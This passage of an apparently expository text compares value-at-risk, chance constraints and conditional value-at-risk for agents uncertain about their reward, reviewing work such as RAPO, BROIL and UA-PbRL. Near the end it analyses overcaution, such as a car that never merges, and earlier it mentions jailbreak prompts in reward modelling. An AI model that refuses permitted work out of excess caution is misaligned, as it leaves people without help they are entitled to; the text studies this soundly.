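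The Gaussian formula reverses the ranking. Bold's possible return of −40 makes its standard deviation large, so the formula penalises Bold for an outcome that does not affect true VaR at this level. An agent that uses the formula as a shortcut for VaR may therefore be far more cautious than its designers intended.

### The chance of doing worse than before

For developers of language models, the performance of the model they started from is a natural target for a chance constraint. Banerjee and colleagues define "risk" as the probability that the new policy does no better than this reference policy under the true reward function, and ask how to limit the change in policy to minimize this risk.

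Their policy π lists the probability of each response, and π₀ is the reference policy. The developer has a reward estimate R and solves

maximise R·π subject to ½(π − π₀)ᵀH(π − π₀) ≤ ε.

The constraint defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the reference policy to be acceptable. The number ε sets the region's size, and the matrix H sets its shape by determining how much each change in the policy counts toward the limit. If H is the identity matrix, equal changes in any two responses' probabilities count equally. The usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for moving away from the reference policy corresponds approximately to an H that gives more weight to changes in unlikely responses. Neither choice of H depends on how reliable the reward estimates are.

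The theorem assumes that R is Gaussian, with the true reward r* as its mean and Σ as its covariance matrix. It states that H = Σ gives the lowest risk of any such trust region, provided the region is small enough that no response's probability reaches zero. The proof for a single prompt has four steps.

1. The best change in policy is d = (1/β)H⁻¹(R − c), where c is a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The size of the trust region affects only β, a positive number that sets the length of the step.
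2. Because H is symmetric, the true gain r*·d has the same sign as R·v, where v = H⁻¹(r* − c*) and c* is the matching constant for r*. The vector v doesn't depend on the noise in R.
3. R·v is Gaussian with mean r*·v and standard deviation √(vᵀΣv), so the risk is Φ(−r*·v / √(vᵀΣv)).
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio of that mean to that standard deviation is largest when v is proportional to Σ⁻¹(r* − c), with c again chosen to keep the probabilities adding up to one. Setting H = Σ produces exactly this direction.

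If the errors in different responses' estimates are independent, the rule is to subtract the inverse-variance-weighted mean from each estimate and divide the result by that estimate's variance. Suppose three responses have estimated rewards of 3, 2 and 1, with variances of 9, 1 and 1. An unweighted trust region shifts probability in proportion to 1, 0 and −1, so the first response gains the most. A variance-weighted one shifts it in proportion to about 0.16, 0.42 and −0.58, so the second response gains the most because its estimate, though lower than the first, is much more reliable.

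Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, prove a narrower result, which assumes independent errors and compares the weighted trust region only with the unweighted one. They also point out that the unweighted policy may earn more reward when the reward estimate happens to be accurate.

### What is random in the theorem

The theorem treats the true reward as fixed and the estimate as random. Its risk is the share of possible reward models from the same training process that would lead to a policy no better than the reference. A return profile instead takes the evidence as given and treats the true reward as unknown.

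The two views agree in one case, when the agent considers every reward vector equally plausible before observing the estimate R. Its belief about the true reward is then Gaussian with mean R and covariance Σ, and the probability that the true gain from a change in policy d is zero or less is Φ(−R·d / √(dᵀΣd)). The change that minimises this probability points in the same direction as the one in the theorem. The variance-weighted policy is therefore also the best choice under a chance constraint on the return profile whose target is the reference policy's return under the same reward function. An agent with prior knowledge about the rewards would generally reach a different answer.

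In either view, the risk is a probability, so losing 0.01 relative to the reference policy counts as much as losing 100.

### Does variance weighting help in practice?

Allowing for variance worked well in the three-option simulation described earlier. Banerjee and colleagues found the same in larger simulations with 50 to 1,000 options, where the noisiest estimates had up to 50 times the variance of the most reliable ones. The unweighted trust region led to a worse policy in 16% to 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for the variance-weighted one.

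A simpler precaution than weighting is to subtract a multiple of the variance from each estimated reward. In a comparison of the two, a small penalty made almost no difference, and a larger one usually made the risk much worse. The benefit of weighting also depends on good estimates of the variances. In one set of simulations, the unweighted method had a risk of 3.4%. Weighting reduced this to 2.3% when the variances came from five simulated reward models, but raised it to 5.2% when they came from three.

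Banerjee and colleagues could not apply the theorem's method exactly to language models, because a whole response may have a probability so small that a computer rounds it to zero. They instead used an approximation called RAPO (Risk-Aware Policy Optimization), which divides each centred reward by its estimated variance but keeps the usual KL penalty. They compared the methods on sets of 16 candidate responses, which are small enough for exact answers. When the reference policy strongly favoured some candidates, the risk was 31.8% for the ordinary method, 27.3% for RAPO and 23.4% for the best trust region.

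The main experiment trained two language models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each of twenty reward models supplied the reward in turn, while the other nineteen supplied the variance. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, stood in for the true reward. The table shows how often the trained model did no better than the one it started from, at the smallest and largest distances from the reference policy.

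| Model and distance allowed | Ordinary training | Variance penalty | RAPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-1.4B, smallest | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, largest | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, smallest | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

The theorem does not explain the large improvement for Qwen, because these runs fall outside the small trust regions it covers and RAPO only approximates the optimal rule. The reward models were also weak. On average, each agreed with human raters on only 58.6% of held-out comparisons, where guessing would achieve 50%. This weakness may be why ordinary training so often made Qwen worse, and the gain from caution could be smaller with better reward models.

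The sample sizes are uncertain as well. The description of the experiment gives 20 runs for Qwen, which would make each percentage accurate to within about 10 points, but the table lists between 60 and 69 runs. The gap between RAPO and ordinary training is wider than 10 points whichever count is right. In a further test with five reward models instead of twenty, the risk of ordinary training at the smallest distance rose from 27.7% to 48.2%, even though ordinary training doesn't use the variance. The change presumably reflects which reward models and runs went into each average, so comparisons between ensemble sizes aren't very informative. RAPO still had the lowest risk at every ensemble size.

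### A low quantile for each response

Thresholds can also apply to single responses. In distributional preference learning, a method by Siththaranjan and co-authors, the reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response instead of one number. The range is meant to capture influences on the raters that the data does not record, such as whether a rater judged responses by helpfulness or by harmlessness.

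Siththaranjan and co-authors applied this to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model give harmful answers. A detailed answer to a dangerous question might get a high reward from raters who value helpfulness and a very low one from raters who value harmlessness, and still average higher than a refusal. Scoring each response by a low quantile of its predicted rewards favours the refusal, as long as enough of the distribution reflects the raters who value harmlessness.

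In 2025, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan tried to get similar information with fewer resources. They asked a language model to represent a diverse population and give each text a range of scores, with a wider range where people would disagree strongly. They treated every score in the range as equally likely and used the variance in training. The trained policies' rewards varied less than those from ordinary training. But they defined the true reward as the midpoint of the range, so the experiment did not test whether the ranges matched real disagreement between people.

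Both methods deal with a different uncertainty from the one in a return profile. If raters want different things, there may be no single correct reward function, and collecting more comparisons will not resolve the disagreement. Scoring each response separately can also undervalue a policy that mixes responses, as described earlier.

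## How threshold rules fail on catastrophic outcomes

VaR does not depend on how bad the worst cases are, so maximising it can be more reckless than maximising the mean. If Bold's return under R10 were −40 million instead of −40, its VaR at α = 0.2 would still be 12, but its mean would fall from 6.8 to about −4 million. Even a risk-neutral agent would then refuse Bold, while an agent that maximises VaR would still choose it.

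The gain from taking such a risk can be tiny. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one option costs a robot 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another has the same probabilities but lowers the 2 to 1.99 and raises the 3 to 10 billion. At a tail level of 0.3, VaR ignores the last outcome and compares 2 with 1.99. The robot therefore accepts a one-in-five chance of losing 10 billion to save 0.01.

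Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, explains that two distributions can have the same value at risk (VaR) even if they agree only near the quantile. A position with a thin tail of extreme losses can therefore have the same VaR as one with a heavy tail, which Tasche calls a main criticism of the measure.

A smaller α helps only if the designer knows roughly how likely the disasters are. At α = 0.05 the agent rejects Bold, but it would accept a similar policy with a 4% chance of disaster. Kou and Peng prefer median shortfall, but they acknowledge that it also ignores the size of losses beyond a threshold. For the worst 20% of reward functions, it still gives Bold a score of 12.

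### Optimisation pushes losses past the threshold

An agent that searches for the policy with the highest VaR can also create disasters. Suppose an agent that follows Steady could rearrange its work to gain 1 under each of R1 to R8 and lose 1,000 under each of R9 and R10. The change raises its VaR at α = 0.2 from 4 to 5, so the agent makes it. It would do the same if the loss were a million, because VaR at this level does not depend on how low the returns under R9 and R10 are.

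Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), found a similar effect in an investment model. Their investor maximises the expected utility of wealth at a future date, but must keep the probability of ending below a floor at α or less. The investor can buy wealth for any future market state, and wealth for the worst states costs the most.

Under the best plan, the investor behaves in good states much like someone without a limit. In moderately bad states, the investor buys enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst states, whose total probability is exactly α, the investor buys no protection, because it is most expensive there and a ruinous shortfall counts the same as a small one under the limit.

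Protection in moderately bad states costs money, which leaves the investor with less wealth in all the other states. When the worst happens, the investor therefore loses more than someone without the limit. Basak and Shapiro show that the plan is equivalent to buying full insurance and selling options that pay out to other people in the worst states.

In Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, an investor with a VaR limit lost only 1% to 10% more in the worst states than an investor without a limit. Basak and Shapiro also tried capping the average loss below the floor, which makes the investor buy some protection even in the worst states. Losses under the VaR limit were often two to ten times as large as under this cap. Most of that difference comes from how well the cap works, but it also shows that the VaR limit does little in the states that worry regulators most.

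Doing well under one reward function can take time and effort away from doing well under others. Suppose an agent maximises its mean return while keeping the chance of a return below 0 to at most 10%. It has three candidate reward functions, A, B and C, and three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Under A (60%) | Under B (30%) | Under C (10%) | Mean | Chance of return below 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
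| Balanced | 10 | −2 | −20 | 3.4 | 40% |
| Shifted | 9 | 0 | −30 | 2.4 | 10% |
| Protective | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0% |

The limit makes the agent choose Shifted instead of Balanced. Shifted meets the target under B by neglecting what matters under C, so the worst return falls from −20 to −30.

This example borrows its mechanism from Basak and Shapiro, but their theorem doesn't apply directly because in their market the worst states are always the most expensive to protect. An agent may be able to avoid disaster under a severe reward function while giving up little under the others, and then it has no reason to neglect that function. The reward functions at risk of neglect are those that conflict with the others.

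The result is also disputed in finance. Basak and Shapiro impose the limit once, at the start, while banks recalculate their VaR regularly. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* argues that VaR limits have a bad reputation because of models that are static or dynamically inconsistent, and that the concerns do not apply in a dynamically consistent model. But Basak and Shapiro report that the best plan kept the same structure when they applied the limit repeatedly. A thesis, *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits*, finds that imposing the limit again partway through reduces excessive risk-taking, though a cap on expected losses reduces it more. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) find that the problem is less severe when prices can jump suddenly, because the possibility of jumps pushes the investor towards full insurance.

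Frequent recalculation would probably help less with uncertain rewards than it does in markets, where it caps how much a trader can hold at any moment and so limits losses even in a crash. With uncertain rewards, the same reward function is correct in every period. A threshold that excludes R10 today will exclude it tomorrow unless the agent has learned something about the reward by then.

### Small risks across many tasks

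A threshold can also fail when an agent applies it to one task at a time. *Risk Measures and Margining Control* (Calafiore and Massai, 2016) gives an example with two bonds, each with a 4% chance of a default that loses 100. At a tail level of 5%, each bond alone has a VaR of zero. If the defaults are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the two bonds together have a VaR of 100. This violates subadditivity, and for the same reason VaR can score a mixture of two policies below either of them.

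With more tasks the gap becomes much larger. Suppose an agent performs 100 tasks, each with a 0.9% chance of disaster. Every task passes a 1% threshold. If the disasters are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.991^100 ≈ 59.5%.

To keep this chance below 1%, the designer would have to limit each task's chance of disaster to about 0.01%, roughly a ninetieth of its current level.

Now suppose all 100 tasks depend on the same reward function, which has a 0.9% chance of being disastrously wrong. The chance of any disaster stays at 0.9%, but if one happens, all 100 tasks fail. The table compares the two cases when a successful task earns 1 and a disaster earns −1,000.

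| | Independent disasters | One shared reward function |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of at least one disaster | 59.5% | 0.9% |
| Average number of disasters | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean total return | −801 | −801 |
| Sum of the 100 separate VaRs at 1% | 100 | 100 |
| VaR of the total return at 1% | −3,904 | 100 |

Checking each task separately misses the danger in both cases. Applying VaR to the total return reveals the independent disasters, because the probability that four or more of them occur is about 1.3%. It still misses the shared disaster, whose probability is below the threshold however many tasks it affects. The mean is the same in both columns, and bad enough that an agent would do better to leave all the tasks alone.

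Tasche notes that VaR's lack of subadditivity might give a large firm an incentive to split into two smaller ones. A developer could similarly get a dangerous project approved by dividing it into tasks that each pass the threshold. Requiring the developer to assess the whole project prevents this when the risks are independent.

The shared case is more natural for a return profile, since a single reward function is correct for everything the agent does for a user. The damage may be smaller than in the table if the agent does its tasks one after another and someone notices the first failure. That safeguard is weaker if many copies of the agent work at once or if the harm takes time to appear.

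### The choice can change suddenly

A threshold rule becomes more cautious abruptly rather than gradually as evidence of danger accumulates. With α still at 0.2, the original version of Bold, which returns −40 under R10, has a VaR of 12 while the probability of R10 rises from 1% to 20%. At 20.1%, the VaR drops to −40 and the agent switches to Steady, although Bold's mean has fallen by only about 0.05 since 20%, from 1.6 to 1.55.

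The agent's choice can therefore depend on differences too small to measure. Suppose a disastrous reward function has a probability of exactly 5%, α is also 5%, and the agent draws 2,000 independent reward functions from its posterior. About 100 of the draws will be disastrous, give or take 10. The agent accepts the policy if 100 are disastrous but rejects it if 101 are, so two runs of the same method could easily give opposite results.

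These jumps require a gap between possible returns, but an agent that optimises under a threshold tends to produce such gaps. Prices in Basak and Shapiro's model vary continuously, yet the investor ends up either at or above the floor, or well below it. The investor never plans to finish just short of the floor, because a near miss counts as a failure and still costs money to arrange.

The same incentive affects the investor's behaviour before the final date. When the market is close to the boundary between moderately bad and very bad states, the investor holds more stock than someone without a limit would, hoping to get back to the floor. If the market doesn't recover, the losses are larger, but the limit already allows wealth to end below the floor in those states.

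### When a threshold is enough

One reply to these objections is to use several thresholds at once. The trading losses of 2007–2009 cast doubt on rules that set a single VaR limit for banks. Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2012), in *When more is less*, then studied how well several VaR limits control a bank's CVaR.

Setting several thresholds limits both how bad likely disasters can be and the agent's freedom to create them. For example, the designer might require a return of at least 5 with probability 80%, at least −10 with probability 95% and at least −100 with probability 99%. Bold meets the first requirement but fails the second, whether its return under R10 is −40 or −40 million. The agent also can't accept a loss of 1,000 under R9 and R10 to gain 1 under the other reward functions, because R9 and R10 have a combined probability of 20%.

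They don't protect against disasters with a probability below 1%, and the agent's choice can still change suddenly when a probability crosses one of the levels. They also don't account for risks that build up over many tasks, unless the designer applies them to the total. Requiring a minimum return under every possible reward function would cover the remaining disasters, but that is worst-case planning. Majumdar and Pavone object that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

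A second defence applies when losses have a known limit. If the return can't be lower than L, then

E[X] ≥ (1 − α) VaR_α(X) + αL,

because the policy earns at least its VaR with probability 1 − α and at least L otherwise. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so that returns lie between 0 and 10. A policy with a VaR of 6 at α = 0.05 must then have a mean of at least 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. Ignoring the worst 5% of reward functions can't hide a very low mean.

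A limit on losses restricts how bad a hidden disaster can be, how much an optimising agent can sacrifice and how far the score can jump, but it doesn't stop losses from adding up over many tasks. The designer must also establish the limit separately, because a position with a bounded maximum loss can have the same VaR as one with unbounded losses, as Calafiore and Massai illustrate. Clipping rewards to a fixed range doesn't limit the harm itself if the scale gives a reward of 0 both to a rude answer and to one that gets somebody killed.

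Threshold rules work best for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a collision. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for these events, and object to them only when costs can take a range of values. Suppose every policy earns 0 if there is no collision and −c if there is one. Policies then differ only in p, the probability of a collision, and a policy's mean reward is −pc. Because the loss from a collision is always c, a limit on p doesn't need to account for its size, and an agent can't make a collision worse in exchange for gains elsewhere.

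The designer should still work with the probability instead of the VaR. At α = 0.01, policies with collision probabilities of 0.1% and 0.9% both have a VaR of 0, although the second is nine times as likely to cause a collision. A limit on each journey must also be much stricter than the acceptable risk over a year of driving. A tiny change in the estimate of p can still make a policy just under the limit unacceptable, but this matters little if the limit was sensible.

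Few return profiles are this simple. The cleaning robot's would be if a single crossing completely ruined the red floor, because only the probability that the floor is delicate would then matter. But if each crossing does a little more damage, five crossings are worse than one, even though that probability is the same for both.

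## The case for averaging the worst cases: conditional value-at-risk

VaR marks where the tail of a return profile begins, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages the returns inside that tail. With ten equally likely reward functions and α = 0.2, the tail consists of the two reward functions under which a policy does worst. Bold earns −40 and 12 under its worst two, so its CVaR is −14. Middling earns −3 and 1, for a CVaR of −1, and Steady has a CVaR of 4. The agent therefore chooses Steady, although it chose Bold under VaR at the same α.

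Averaging the worst cases fixes the main faults of a threshold. If Bold's return under R10 fell to −40 million, its CVaR would fall to about −20 million. An agent that follows Steady would also reject a change that gains 1 under eight reward functions and loses 1,000 under the other two, because its CVaR would fall from 4 to −996. In the example of 100 tasks that share one reward function, each task's CVaR at 1% is about −900, so the agent would decline them all.

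CVaR also changes gradually with the evidence. If R10 has probability p, between 0 and 20%, Bold's CVaR at α = 0.2 is 12 − 260p. As p rises, the score falls steadily from 12 to −40, whereas VaR drops all at once. The agent switches to Steady once p passes about 3%.

### A formula for a finite list of returns

Many textbooks define CVaR as the average of the returns at or below the VaR. Brown and colleagues point out that this definition works only for continuous distributions, and an agent usually has a finite sample of reward functions. For example, Bold's VaR at α = 0.2 is 12, and all ten of its returns are at or below 12, so the textbook definition gives 6.8, the mean of all ten. Averaging only the returns strictly below 12 gives −40, the worst case. Neither number is the average over the worst fifth of the returns.

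A formula that Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, credit to Rockafellar and Uryasev avoids the problem. For returns, it is

CVaR_α(X) = max over σ of { σ − (1/α) E[(σ − X)₊] },

where (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which X falls short of σ, or zero if it doesn't. The number σ acts as a target. Raising it by one small unit adds one unit to the first term and subtracts P(X < σ)/α units through the second. Raising the target therefore pays until the probability of missing it reaches α, which happens at the VaR. At that point, the formula takes the VaR and subtracts the average shortfall within the tail.

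For Bold, the best target is 12. Bold's reward falls short of it only under R10, by 52, so the formula gives 12 − 5 × 0.1 × 52 = −14. For Middling, every target from 1 to 8 gives −1, so the choice of convention that moved its VaR between 1 and 8 does not affect its CVaR.

### Doubting the probabilities

CVaR is also the lowest mean that a policy could have if the probabilities were wrong by a limited amount. Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities of the reward functions, and let q₁ to qₙ be any other probabilities that multiply each of them by at most 1/α. Then

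CVaR_α(X) = min over q of Σ qᵢXᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α and Σ qᵢ = 1.

This is called the dual form. At α = 0.2, each probability of 0.1 can rise as high as 0.5. The worst case for Bold puts 0.5 on R10 and 0.5 on reward functions that pay 12, which gives −14. The worst case for Middling puts 0.5 on each of R9 and R10, which gives −1. Steady earns 4 whatever the probabilities are.

The proof takes one line. For any allowed q and any target σ,

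Σ qᵢXᵢ = σ − Σ qᵢ(σ − Xᵢ) ≥ σ − Σ qᵢ(σ − Xᵢ)₊ ≥ σ − (1/α) Σ pᵢ(σ − Xᵢ)₊.

The first inequality holds because replacing negative shortfalls with zero can only lower the result, and the second follows from the limit on each qᵢ. So no allowed q gives a mean below the CVaR. The mean equals the CVaR when q gives each reward function as much probability as the limit permits, starting with the worst, until no probability is left.

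The dual form matters because the agent's reward distribution may be wrong, which was the main weakness of taking the average. A policy with a CVaR of 4 at α = 0.2 has a mean of at least 4 under every distribution that makes no reward function more than five times as likely as the agent believed. The guarantee doesn't extend to reward functions that the agent left out, because it gave them a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by five.

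Every coherent risk measure has a similar form. Artzner and colleagues proved in 1999 that, for a finite list of outcomes, a score U satisfies the four axioms exactly when there is a set Q of probability distributions such that

U(X) = min over q in Q of Σ qᵢXᵢ.

Freddy Delbaen, one of the co-authors, later extended the theorem to infinitely many outcomes.

One direction is easy to check. If every return rises, so does every mean, including the lowest. Adding a constant to all the returns, or multiplying them by a positive number, does the same to every mean, and so to the lowest. The lowest mean of a sum of two profiles is at least the sum of their lowest means, because we evaluate the sum under a single distribution, while the separate minimums can come from different ones.

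The proof of the other direction is geometric. Because the risk −U is subadditive, U(X + Y) is at least U(X) + U(Y). Together with homogeneity, this makes U concave, so U is the minimum of the planes that touch its graph from above. Homogeneity also makes these planes pass through the origin, so each has the form Σ qᵢXᵢ. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, and translation invariance makes the weights add up to one, so they are probabilities.

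For the mean, Q contains only the agent's own distribution. For worst-case planning, Q contains every distribution, and for CVaR it is somewhere between the two. VaR has no such set because it isn't coherent. Accepting all four axioms therefore means planning for the worst distribution in some set, but the size of that set still has to be chosen.

### Finding the best policy with BROIL

Brown and colleagues built CVaR into a method called Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, or BROIL. It maximises a mixture of two scores,

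λ E[X] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α(X),

where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives the mean, and λ = 0 gives pure CVaR. The method has five steps.

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior and give each a probability of 1/N.
2. Treat the policy's occupancy vector u as the unknown. Its entries cannot be negative, and the visits to each state must equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals.
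3. Add an unknown target σ and an unknown shortfall zᵢ for each reward function, with zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ ≥ σ − u·Rᵢ.
4. Maximise λ(1/N) Σ u·Rᵢ + (1 − λ)[σ − (1/(αN)) Σ zᵢ].
5. Convert the best u into a policy. In each state, the probability of an action is its share of that state's visits.

The objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Maximising VaR required searching over which reward functions to ignore, whereas this program finds the tail and the policy together.

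A grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes to solve on a laptop. Brown and colleagues compare this with about two hours for an earlier method that maximised CVaR on a similar grid with a known reward function. That method solved a harder problem because its risk came from chance events. Chow and Ghavamzadeh explain that the best policy then depends on the losses the agent has already incurred, so the planner must track them. A return profile already averages over chance events, so the agent can ignore how earlier ones turned out.

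Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a problem in which a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. The machine ages in four stages. Replacing parts has a roughly known cost, while doing nothing is cheap on average but might be very expensive, especially for an old machine. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and defined the tail as the worst 1%, or 20 reward functions. The policy that maximized the mean return never replaced anything. The policy that maximized only CVaR always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes, at random, in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ gave policies with a slightly lower average return and a much better return in the tail.

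The second test was the grid of white and red cells described earlier, with a tail of 5%. The policy for the mean took the shortest way out from the top right, straight through the red cells. One might expect a cautious policy to avoid red altogether, but the pure CVaR policy still crossed one red cell, at the far right. Some reward functions in the posterior make white cells costly too, and red ones only slightly worse, so a long detour through white is also a risk. (A variant that scores each policy relative to the demonstrator did avoid red when λ was small.)

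Brown and colleagues also ran two older methods on this grid. LPAL plans for the worst reward function, even if that function contradicts the demonstration. It avoided red, but it was also designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell, which made its policy so random that it didn't always leave quickly. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning sometimes took shortcuts through red and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL had better average and tail returns than both.

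These tests show that the method finds sensible policies, but they are weak evidence that it makes agents safer. Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the same sampled reward functions that BROIL had used for planning, which gave BROIL an advantage. Neither test measured performance under a true reward function that the agent has to infer.

### Larger problems

The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known environment. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements with PG-BROIL, which improves a neural-network policy by trial and error. After each batch of runs, PG-BROIL calculates the average return under every candidate reward function and finds σ by trying each of those averages. It then adjusts the policy, giving reward functions in the tail a weight of pᵢ[λ + (1 − λ)/α] and the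 others a weight of pᵢλ. It uses the same runs for every reward function, so the agent needs no extra experience.

In one test, a simulated robot had to learn from three comparisons between demonstrations that it should collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. The comparisons were ambiguous because the robot also spent more time in the white central area in the better demonstrations. The average reward function valued being in the white area about as much as collecting rubbish. A robot trained on that average collected 1.6 pieces per episode and spent 1.2 steps in the grey border, while one trained with PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces and spent 0.1 steps there. Some candidate reward functions penalised being in the white area, so a robot that had to do reasonably well under those too couldn't earn its reward by staying there.

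This robot was only mildly cautious. The test used λ = 0.8, a tail of 5% and 20 sampled reward functions, so the tail contained a single reward function, which counted six times as much as each of the others.

In another test, a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered. The average reward function gave this region a positive value for no good reason. An arm trained on that reward function spent 13.5 steps per episode in the region, compared with 1.7 for PG-BROIL, and both reached the target about equally well. In a boxing video game, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 more hits landed than received, while no other method averaged more than 1.7.

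Here, unlike in the BROIL tests, Javed and colleagues measured success by what the robot was supposed to do. But when they compared PG-BROIL with other methods on the rubbish and boxing tests, they used the value of λ that scored best. A designer who doesn't know the true reward function could not have identified that value. The arm and boxing results also come from only three training runs each. A further run of the rubbish test averaged 2.0 steps in the grey border, so 0.1 may not be typical.

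### When uncertainty comes from too few comparisons

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, address a different source of uncertainty, which is that people compare some kinds of behaviour often and others rarely. A standard reward model doesn't account for this. Their method, UA-PbRL, treats each comparison as a vote for one stretch of behaviour and against another, and assigns lower confidence where there are few votes. A neural network then predicts the mean and spread of the reward at each step, and the agent maximises the CVaR of its total reward at α = 0.1.

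The most informative comparison is between UA-PbRL and a version that uses the same reward model but maximises the mean. The table gives results for both on two simulated robots that must reach a goal on the far side of a risky region. Higher rewards are better, and "worst 10%" is the average reward over the worst 10 of 100 episodes.

| Robot and objective | Mean reward | Worst 10% | Steps in risky region |
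|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant, mean | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53.2 |
| Ant, CVaR | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 |
| Swimmer, mean | −2,575 | −4,070 | 230.8 |
| Swimmer, CVaR | −2,913 | −3,498 | 113.6 |

CVaR lowered the Ant robot's mean reward by 7% and improved its worst episodes by 16%. For the Swimmer, it lowered the mean reward by 13% and improved the worst episodes by 14%. The uncertainty estimates mattered about as much as the choice of risk measure. When Xu and colleagues kept CVaR but discarded the vote information, the Ant's worst episodes averaged −2,577, nearly as bad as when they used the mean instead of CVaR.

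These results are weaker evidence about uncertain rewards than they seem. The region was risky because random noise disturbed the robots' movements there, during both data collection and testing, so the worst episodes were mostly unlucky ones under a single true reward function. UA-PbRL's CVaR also differs from the CVaR of a return profile, because the method treats an unknown reward like a noisy one and makes a fresh draw each time. Errors that would persist under one wrong reward function can therefore cancel out over a long run.

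Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B, and report fewer harmful answers than with ordinary training. They argue that harmful text is rare in the data and therefore uncertain, so a cautious model avoids it. But they chose training data with more safe answers than harmful ones. If harmful answers were more common, safe answers would be uncertain, and the same caution could lead the model to avoid them.

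*Learning to be cautious*, a 2021 framework by Mohammedalamen and colleagues, is closer to BROIL. It samples N reward models from an ensemble of neural networks and improves the policy's average return under the k worst of them, so k/N corresponds to α. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends the framework to agents that cannot always observe their reward and may never get an accurate estimate of it in unfamiliar states. CVaR suits this situation because waiting for more evidence would not help.

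### What happens outside the tail

An agent that maximises pure CVaR gains nothing from doing better outside the tail. Suppose one policy earns 4 under R1 and R2 and 100 under the other eight reward functions, while another earns 4.01 under all ten. At α = 0.2 the agent chooses the second policy, giving up about 77 in average return to gain 0.01 in the tail. The agent still can't ignore the other eight reward functions entirely, because any of them would enter the tail if the return under it fell below 4.

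BROIL's mixture solves this problem, and in the example even λ = 0.001 reverses the choice. The mixture is also coherent. In its dual form, each reward function's probability can rise but never fall below λ times its original value, so no reward function drops out.

In the running example with α = 0.2, the mixture chooses Steady if λ is below about 0.69, Middling up to about 0.96, and Bold above that. The designer must set two numbers instead of one, and the weights still change abruptly at the edge of the tail. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.05, a reward function just outside the tail gets a sixth of the weight of one just inside it.

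Javed and colleagues think this jump is probably why training sometimes became unstable when λ was close to zero. In a navigation test, the policy trained with λ = 0 had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2, even though it was trained to maximise only CVaR.

### Too much caution

Concentrating on the tail can also make an agent useless. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway, and offer it as a reason to keep some weight on the mean.

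Overcaution is more likely when the tail contains reward functions that shouldn't be there. At α = 0.01, a reward function with a probability of 1% can determine the whole score. Such reward functions fit the evidence worst, and their probabilities depend heavily on the prior and on assumptions about how often demonstrators make mistakes. In the grid test, the CVaR policy departed from the demonstration in one cell because the model allowed for occasional errors by the demonstrator. When Brown and colleagues assumed a more reliable demonstrator, the policy matched every demonstrated action.

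With an ensemble of ten reward models and α = 0.1, CVaR is the lowest of the ten scores, so one badly trained model can rule out any policy by scoring it low enough. VaR at a slightly higher α would ignore that model, whether its low score was mistaken or correct. An agent that is sometimes too cautious under CVaR may be better than one that ignores a possible catastrophe under VaR, but a designer might reasonably disagree if the lowest scores are mostly noise.

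### Choosing α

The definition of CVaR does not specify α, and the choice of α can determine which option is selected. In the running example, pure CVaR selects Steady when α is below 0.45, Middling when it is between 0.45 and 0.85, and Bold when it is above 0.85. The usual values of 1%, 5% and 10%, which come from finance and statistics, all result in Steady.

In the dual form, 1/α is the largest factor by which the designer thinks the reward distribution might understate the probability of a reward function. If that factor is two, α should be 0.5, and the agent chooses Middling. An α of 0.01 makes sense only if the designer thinks the probabilities might be too low by a factor of 100. Choosing α is still a judgement, but it depends on the quality of the evidence, which the designer can investigate, and not just on a taste for caution.

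Experiments narrow the range a little for particular tasks. Javed and colleagues found that changing λ had almost no effect on their robots' behaviour when the tail was 20% or more, so only smaller tails made the robots noticeably cautious. A designer can also plot the mean against the CVaR for several values of λ, as Brown and colleagues did, and look for a point where a small loss in one brings a large gain in the other.

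Hahami and colleagues avoid the choice by using a score based on exponential weighting instead. When the reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the score is μ − σ²/(2β), where β is the strength of the usual KL penalty. β therefore sets the degree of caution, which needs no separate tuning. But developers don't usually choose β based on how much they distrust their reward model, and weakening the penalty makes the score more cautious even if the evidence about the reward hasn't changed.

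## The case for weighting every quantile: spectral risk measures

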